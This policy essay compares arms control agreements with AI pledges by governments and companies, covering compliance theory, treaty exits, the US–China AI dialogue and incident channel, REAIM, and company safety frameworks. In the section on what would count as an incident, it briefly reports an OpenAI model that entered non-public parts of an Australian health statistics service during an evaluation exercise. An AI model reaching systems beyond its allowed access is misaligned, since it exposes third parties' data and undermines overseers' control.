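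Design and interests are easier to separate in cases where one changed and the other did not. In the three cases below, the design stayed much the same and conduct followed the government's aims. The Iran deal had the same text and inspectors in 2018 as in 2016, but the United States had a different president. Under the same Vienna Document, Russia admitted Swiss inspectors in May 2021 and refused Latvian ones eight months later. The Helsinki reviews worked in much the same way at Madrid and Vienna, but Soviet conduct improved only under a leader who wanted better relations with the West.

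There are fewer examples of the reverse. Six Asia-Pacific states made their interdiction exercises much more regular by taking turns as hosts, although nothing suggests their interest had grown. The Belgrade rule on adjournment may have kept the angriest delegates from leaving permanently. Design seems to help an arrangement survive periods when governments are indifferent or annoyed, but it has helped much less when a government wanted to leave.

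### Promises that ask little

Governments choose how much to promise, which makes their record of keeping promises hard to interpret. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep.

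The board member failed to measure the difficulty of the music. Downs and his co-authors call the equivalent for agreements "depth of cooperation", the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is distinct from an agreement's effect, which is what actually changes.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them, and each values the next period at 0.95 times the current one. As the agreed reduction grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a reduction of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain more than about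 37 per cent.

The history of nuclear treaties partly fits this argument. SALT II allowed each side 40 per cent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. Total nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles on bombers, could rise by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. START went further, cutting the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent, yet neither it nor the INF Treaty provided any punishment for cheating. Downs and colleagues admit that these treaties may be exceptions, but they doubt that the earlier Soviet build-up is a fair guide to what Moscow would have done without them after its political system changed. Treating it as one would be like crediting NATO with the whole difference between German behaviour during the Second World War and after it. The same doubt applies to the initiatives of 1991.

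Their article responded to a more hopeful paper. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had argued that breaches very often do not come from a calculated decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, a government may lack the means to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may change. On this view, punishment is the wrong remedy, and states should settle disputes about meaning, help those that are struggling to comply, and make conduct easier to see. Chayes and Chayes also thought an agreement needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given the concerns it is meant to protect.

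They distinguished compliance from success. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They thought the overall level of compliance could not be established empirically, and they defended states' tendency to comply only as a plausible starting assumption.

Against this, Downs and his co-authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but vague wording doesn't explain the oversized cruisers. More openness might have helped, since the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. But American officials also did little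 about the violations they knew of or suspected, partly for domestic political reasons.

Each side of this dispute can explain some of the ten arrangements. Iran's small excess of heavy water in 2016 was the kind of breach that Chayes and Chayes had in mind, and inspection and a shipment abroad resolved it. Some participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative lack the laws they need to hold suspect cargo, so legal help would be more useful than a threat. But the breaches that ended commitments, by Congress in 1924 and President Trump in 2018, were deliberate. Secretary Hughes tried to clear up misunderstandings in 1924, and the attempt backfired.

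The Iran deal also supports the claim that deep commitments need enforcement, although its enforcement was one-sided. The deal demanded a great deal of Iran and offered large rewards, backed by the threat that UN sanctions would return. If the United States broke the deal, it would face no sanctions. Iran could respond by expanding its nuclear programme, but that was slow and dangerous.

### When relations turn hostile

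The strategist Colin Gray was more pessimistic than either side. He argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail because the hostility that makes states want limits on each other's weapons also stops them from agreeing on limits that matter. In his view, states on good terms can agree easily but have little need to.

Russia's conduct since 2014 fits this well. As its relations with the West worsened, it kept monitors out of Crimea, ignored questions about its troops and stopped supplying military data. It thereby withheld the access and information its neighbours most needed in a crisis. Yet the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran or North Korea when it made nuclear deals with them, and both countries still curbed their programmes. Hostile governments can evidently honour demanding commitments for a time if each gets something it wants.

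Commitments have also failed for reasons other than hostility. The United States and Japan were at peace in 1924 and their diplomats wanted to keep the agreement. In practice, the United States moved away from the text of the missile regime largely because manufacturers were losing drone sales, some to companies in friendly countries. Gray's argument also explains observance better than survival, since the Helsinki meetings continued through the worst years of the late Cold War.

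### The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won

A promise can last a long time if it requires nothing specific. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the statement on 3 January 2022. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes how Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the statement in Shenzhen.

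This commitment has survived for 41 years by the definition used for the others. Every government has observed it, but nobody fought a nuclear war in the forty years before 1985 either. It is hard to say what, short of such a war, would breach it. The two leaders signed even though China has increased its arsenal to more than 600 warheads and Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia.

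The rest of the Shenzhen declaration is similarly undemanding. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave it no venue or agenda, and they announced no negotiations on reducing weapons. They did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran or, according to Croucher, Gaza, Sudan or Taiwan. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 summit statement was more specific. It named the conflicts in Afghanistan and Cambodia and the Iran-Iraq war, and it welcomed an agreement to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, which anyone could later check had been done.

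Reuters reported that Putin acknowledged after the meeting that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply. According to a Russian transcript of his press conference, when a Russian journalist asked whether the United States could be trusted to carry out agreements, he replied that agreements that are not fully carried out are better than none.

He has a point if the alternative is silence. If leaders who signed the sentence later make nuclear threats, others can quote it back to them, and officials can use a promised dialogue to ask for a meeting. But an agreement that requires governments to do something can be worth having even if they only partly carry it out. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water limit in 2016 but still gave up most of its centrifuges. The Shenzhen sentence contains no task that a government could even partly carry out.

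### Binding treaties that ended

If legal force made promises last, treaties should have a clearly better record. Several of the main ones have ended or lost their most important members:

| Treaty | In force from | American exit | Main American reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | It prohibited the missile defences that Washington wanted |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
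| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | 2020 | Russia was restricting flights over parts of its territory |

The first of these exits is the purest case of changed interests. The United States could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without accusing Russia of cheating, because the text let either side withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The other two followed complaints about Russian conduct that inspections and years of meetings had failed to resolve. Russia also left Open Skies in 2021, but the treaty stayed in force for its other members.

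Legal form did add some delay, since each treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal and the Iran deal required none. Those six months gave allies and opponents time to argue, but they didn't change the outcome in any of the three cases. Ratification added less protection than one might expect, because it makes a treaty harder to enter than to leave. American presidents withdrew from all three without a Senate vote.

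The first two treaties lasted about thirty years each, much longer than the Iran deal or the Agreed Framework. The missile regime and the Helsinki Final Act have lasted longer still, but neither limits anyone's arsenal. A fair comparison would need a treaty and a political commitment with equally demanding terms. Such pairs are rare because states choose an agreement's form and terms together. The Vienna Document comes closest, but it required less than the treaties it outlasted.

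Legal form may matter more for what governments can promise. In 2009 Russia said it could admit American inspectors only under a ratified treaty. This isn't a general rule, since the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in 1986 under a political commitment. But where a country's law or officials require a treaty for inspections, a political commitment can't include them.

### What larger samples show

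Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died, half within twenty years of their founding. Their average age at death was 23.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each characteristic changes a body's risk of ceasing to exist at any given age. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower. Technical and scientific bodies had a risk about 40 per cent lower than economic ones. Security bodies had a risk about 80 per cent higher than economic ones, but this difference was statistically significant only when the model counted bodies that merged or passed their work to a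 successor as surviving.

The link between membership and survival could be reverse causation, because successful organisations attract members. The First World War offers a partial check, since membership in 1914 can't be a result of surviving the war. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the war, 16 died during it or in the decade after. The survivors had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, compared with 7 for those that died. This matches the pattern among the ten arrangements, although the survivors were also more often global and technical. Deaths also rose in periods of upheaval, from 5 per cent of existing organisations in the 1980s to 18 per cent in the 1990s, as one would expect if shifts in power and interests cause many of them.

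These figures can't show whether a secretariat helps, because every organisation in the sample had a headquarters or secretariat. The natural comparison is with informal bodies. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020) lists 149 groups of three or more states that held recurrent high-level meetings without a treaty or a secretariat, including the missile regime and the Proliferation Security Initiative. By 2017, only 19 (13 per cent) had ended without being replaced. Another 36 had gained a treaty, a secretariat or both, as the Helsinki process did. The remaining 94 were still informal and were 19 years old on average.

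Vabulas and Snidal call informal bodies "remarkably durable" and compare their death rate of 13 per cent with 34 per cent for formal organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's older dataset. But the higher figure includes organisations that merged or gave way to a successor. Only 110 of the 561 organisations in that dataset, about 20 per cent, expired, fell into disuse or were wound up by their members with no successor, which makes the gap much smaller. Vabulas and Snidal also point out that informal bodies are younger and have had less time to die. Informal bodies that failed quickly probably left the fewest records, so some may be missing from the count.

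Even with these corrections, informal bodies show no sign of dying faster than formal ones. This is surprising because nearly a third of informal bodies deal with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations, and security is where Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found the highest risk of death. But both datasets measure only survival, not observance or effect. They also exclude arrangements between two states, such as the Gentlemen's Agreement, the 1991 initiatives and the Agreed Framework.

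Which states leave an international organisation seems to matter more than how many leave. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), withdrawals in general do not cause organisations to collapse, but the exit of a founding member can hasten their end. Exits by economically powerful states seem to help organisations survive, often because the organisation then reforms or the state returns. The United States was both a founder of the Iran deal and its largest economy, but neither reform nor return followed its exit.

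The choice of an informal arrangement may itself be a sign of domestic opposition. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments often choose this form because it leaves officials in powerful states free to act and lets politicians get round domestic opponents. Using a looser definition that allows a small secretariat, Roger counts 31 informal bodies in 1975 and 179 in 2005, about a third of all those active.

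Those opponents may later prevail. American governments made the Gentlemen's Agreement, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal without a treaty vote in the Senate, and domestic opposition helped to end or weaken all three. A vote might have revealed that opposition sooner, or prevented the bargain. Senate approval would not have guaranteed survival, since the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties by large majorities and later presidents withdrew from both.

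## How AI pledges by governments and companies are built and have held

The oldest of the main AI pledges dates from 2023, so none has yet lasted as long as the Agreed Framework did before it collapsed. It is too early to judge whether the pledges will last, but there has been enough time to start checking whether governments and companies are keeping them. Most of the pledges have few of the features of the older arms control arrangements, and none gives outsiders a right to inspect anything.

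| Pledge | Date | Made by | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action on military AI | February 2023 | About 60 states | Repeated summits |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | A public list of promises |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A deadline for each company to publish its own safety framework |
| Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | United States and China | None beyond the statement |
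| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026 | United States and China | Repeated exchanges, a channel for incidents |
| Joint statement on cryptography | December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | A dated step by each company |

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. The talks planned for September 2026 were the first official ones devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

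Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side of the talks and met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. The talks produced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency line. China was slower to confirm this. When a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry about it on 24 September, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, suggested asking the department responsible (第一财经, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线*, 2026).

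Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments published the agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording is item 7 of 8 in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

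| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
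| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. Either government can now quote the other's publication, which makes this arrangement firmer than the reported handshake in Abu Dhabi over New START's limits, which American officials denied.

The American and Chinese texts probably have the same scope despite their different terms, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. If the new term meant only the most advanced systems, the American text would cover fewer incidents. China kept the old term, although the White House had announced that both leaders would use the new one.

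The governments disagree more about where the dialogue should lead. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*). On 28 September Guo called for a global system of AI governance centred on the UN, and also offered to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both governments can accept an exchange of views because it commits neither to the other's aim.

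The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders. This shift has hardly begun for AI, since the dialogue has no published schedule beyond its next exchange.

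### What would count as an incident

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) immediately noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

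It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to tell China about an incident in June 2026. An OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. The model was American, but the system belonged to a third country and the harm was apparently small. The American government would also have needed to hear about the incident from OpenAI first. The channel connects the two governments, but most AI incidents are likely to begin on computers that neither of them runs.

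The Vienna Document's troop thresholds and 48-hour deadline allowed other governments to establish in 2022 that Russia had failed to follow the rules. Without a threshold or deadline for reporting AI incidents, a government that stays silent about one breaks no identifiable promise. If no reports arrive, there may have been no incidents, or governments may not be reporting them.

Some observers compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Christopher LaRoche also draws on that history in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, but he warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is the false alarm from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the channel might help with it even without precise rules, because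 an official who suspected an attack would at least know where to ask. The channel would do much less against deliberate concealment, because it relies on the government whose model caused the trouble to send the alert. That makes it a confidence-building measure rather than a form of verification.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warns that distrust between the two governments could hinder progress.

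### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next Trump–Xi meeting to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

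The United States and China were not very friendly in the days before the meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Asked the same day about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in this field (第一财经).

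After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, Reuters reported. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

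A promise that humans will take part in every military decision is different from one that covers only the launch of major operations. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so navies can let them fire automatically. The first promise would seem to forbid this, whereas the second would probably allow it. Bessent used the narrower version when he repeated the point, and said that competition over AI would not affect it. He also called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American companies' lead was the best defence against them.

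All of this comes from the American account, and it is hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has described. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The two countries kept their first deadline if the Shenzhen summit counts as the November exchange, as Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote the Korea Times report, had assumed. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue, and as late as 17 November the governments had announced no date for one. The AI dialogue has no rule like Belgrade's requiring participants to schedule their next meeting, although Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

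### Human control of nuclear weapons

A narrower understanding preceded the one Bessent described. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised this in 2022, along with Britain and France, so the statement required nothing new of it. The statement mattered more because China, which had not joined the earlier promise, took this position publicly.

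The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the systems that inform that decision. A government would still be observing it if the president made the final choice after an AI system had identified an attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible replies. There are also no inspections or data exchanges, and it is hard to imagine what a foreign inspector could examine, because states guard their nuclear command software so closely.

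There is no public evidence that either country has broken the promise, and little reason to think either wanted to hand this decision to a machine. Like the sentence about nuclear war that leaders have repeated since 1985, the promise is easy to keep and probably has little effect, though it gives later officials agreed wording to start from.

### The military AI summits

A wider group of states has met three times at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series. Each summit produced a non-binding document that states could endorse:

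| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The documents became more demanding as the support shrank. The Hague document was a general call for responsible use. The A Coruña document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Reuters reported from the summit that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text did not bind them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

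Downs and his co-authors would predict this for a promise that becomes deeper without enforcement. But relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened by 2026, and the Trump administration was generally hostile to international AI rules, so it might have rejected a vaguer text too.

REAIM has survived by the definition used here, since participants still meet, but it has lost the two countries whose conduct matters most. At the summits, participants discuss principles and adopt a new document. Unlike the participants in the Helsinki process, they do not review one another's record on the previous one.

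### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Companies made their first large joint pledge at the White House on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. They also promised to help people find and report flaws, to mark AI-generated audio and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study the risks to society, and to work on problems such as disease and climate change.

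The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force. The pledge had no reporting deadline and no procedure for deciding whether a company had kept its promises.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were more ambitious. Sixteen companies signed at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

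The companies set their own thresholds, much as each member of the missile regime decides how strong a "strong presumption" is. The frameworks were easier to compare because they shared a form, but a company could keep the pledge fully by setting a threshold it never expected to reach.

The Paris summit worked better as a deadline than as a review. Several companies published frameworks in the weeks before it, much as Ukraine shipped out its uranium just before the 2012 Seoul nuclear summit. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August 2025.

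Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a short account of the model's safety testing. Google described the early release as experimental and said it was fulfilling its commitments, but sixty British parliamentarians accused it that August of breaking the Seoul pledge. The critics had the better reading of the pledge's purpose, because calling a model experimental does little to reduce the risk if millions of people can use it. However, the commitments did not give anyone the job of settling the dispute.

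### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises of 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

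The method measures disclosure, so the low score does not show that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company has a good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. But with so little disclosed, outsiders had almost no basis for believing this promise. The nuclear initiatives of 1991 had the same weakness.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said at which capabilities it would pause development. The missing pause thresholds matter because the promise to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every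 criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent, but that is well above the highest actual score, so companies could have improved substantially by adopting what others were already doing.

| Study | What it graded | Result | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence that 16 companies kept the White House commitments | Average 52 per cent, highest 83 per cent | Security of model weights |
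| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Content of 12 published safety frameworks | 8 to 35 per cent | Risk tolerances, thresholds for pausing and unknown risks |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety practices of 8 companies | Highest grade C+ | Plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans |

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The index mostly measures good practice, whether or not a company promised it, so a poor grade is not evidence of a broken pledge.

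None of these studies can show that the pledges changed what companies did. The companies that scored well might have tested their models and published the results anyway. The White House pledge also included things that several companies were already doing. To isolate that pledge's effect, researchers would need to find a practice that companies adopted after signing and that similar companies outside the pledge did not.

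### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Company pledges change more easily than agreements between states because a company can rewrite its own framework without anyone else's consent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and the policy later served as its framework under the Seoul commitments.

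The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. If tests showed that a model had reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would delay deployment or pause training. The company hoped that others would copy the idea, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. Four of the original promises fared as follows:

| Promise | Outcome |
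|---|---|
| Apply stronger safeguards to models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction | Kept in May 2025 |
| Test models at least every three months during development | Softened in October 2024 to six months |
| Define the level above before training a model at the third level | Left out of later versions |
| Pause training whenever safeguards fall behind | Dropped as a unilateral promise in February 2026 |

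The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best evidence that Anthropic's policy had an effect. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it applied the policy's third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter controls on moving the model's weights out of its systems. These safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions, and a company with no policy might have waited for clearer proof of danger before adopting them.

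Even this promise changed before it took effect. About a week before the release, Anthropic amended its security standard to drop the requirement to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Critics saw this as weakening the standard just as it was about to be tested. The new wording made the standard more realistic, but Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had made the change a year earlier.

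Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strict requirements for the most dangerous models mostly moved into the industry recommendations. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report regularly to the public on the risks of its models, to have outsiders review those reports in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them.

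Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had been less conclusive than it expected, so it might be impossible to show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Governments had not acted, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. A single company probably could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

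If the most careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the influence it hoped to use. This argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had well-funded rivals. The promise was meant to bind the company when stopping would be expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that he welcomed the public reports but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

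In repeated-game terms, Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such conditions resemble reciprocity but work differently. In arms control, a state is supposed to refrain from cheating because the other side would then drop its own restraint. Under these AI pledges, companies may loosen their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, even though nothing bound the rival to match them.

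The revisions also make it harder to measure observance. The United States reinterpreted the missile regime without changing its text, so anyone could compare its drone exports with the original wording. Because Anthropic changed the text of its policy, a study that graded the company only against the version in force at the time could find excellent observance throughout, even as the policy's requirements weakened. Anthropic publishes its old versions, so they can be compared, and it has admitted to small lapses such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

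Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish these frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company may still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows companies to weaken their commitments, and it may give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend doing so.

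### The joint statement on cryptography

The newest pledge is narrower and easier to check. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Each company has also moved up its own switch to post-quantum standards and now plans to complete it in the first half of 2027. These standards are designed to resist attack by quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect them.

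The two promises differ in how well outsiders can check them. Anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption methods the servers accept, so outsiders will be able to see part of the switch by July 2027, but not what happens on the companies' internal systems. Nobody outside can confirm that all the staff who know the methods have kept them secret. A leak would show that someone had failed to do so, but might not show who.

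As with the announcements of 1991, two rivals are taking parallel steps in public without a treaty between them, and their motives are similarly hard to interpret. Two companies that have just learned of weaknesses in widely used encryption have good reason to replace it quickly, and each would probably do so whatever the other did.

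## Which features could carry over to AI pledges

Individual researchers have also made AI pledges, one of them five years before the White House commitments. A single scientist has no inspectors, legislature or armed forces, so these pledges are a hard test of how much could carry over from arms control.

### Promises by individual researchers

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. Its central promise is to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons (Fortune, 2018). More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the announcement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). They included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018)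 is still open and now has 5,218 signatures.

People still sign the 2018 pledge on machines that decide by themselves to kill, so it survives, but it has no reporting date or review, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a particular contract counts as "support". In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its own principles. That did not clearly break the pledge, which concerns only machines that make the decision to kill, but the other signatories had no meeting at which they could ask Google DeepMind what the change meant.

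Scientists who design proteins with AI made a more specific promise in 2024, which they developed during and after an October 2023 safety meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at first, promising to avoid research likely to cause overall harm. The number of signatories later passed 170, and the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes their duties to report research practices that concern them and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The screening requirement matters because, as the signatories argued in a passage quoted by The Decoder, a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

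The protein designers also promised to review their commitments regularly, and there has been some follow-up. A workshop in January 2025 produced recommended actions for scientists, policy practitioners and funding bodies, set out in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) names several organisations that backed the commitments at an event the day before the workshop, including the vaccine coalition CEPI. In February 2026 the drug company Generate:Biomedicines mentioned in *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that several of its senior staff had signed as individuals. This follow-up suggests the commitments have survived, but it doesn't show whether signatories buy their DNA as promised, or whether they would have used the same suppliers anyway. Coverage was also incomplete, since Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers, according to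 GeekWire.

States, companies and researchers differ in what they can offer each feature:

| Feature | What it needs | States | Companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Rivals who value one another's restraint and can observe it | Possible between the United States and China | Possible, but competition law may get in the way | Weak, since one person's restraint rarely affects another's |
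| Review meetings | Evidence from insiders | Weak where insiders risk prison | Good if staff have protection | Good in small fields that meet anyway |
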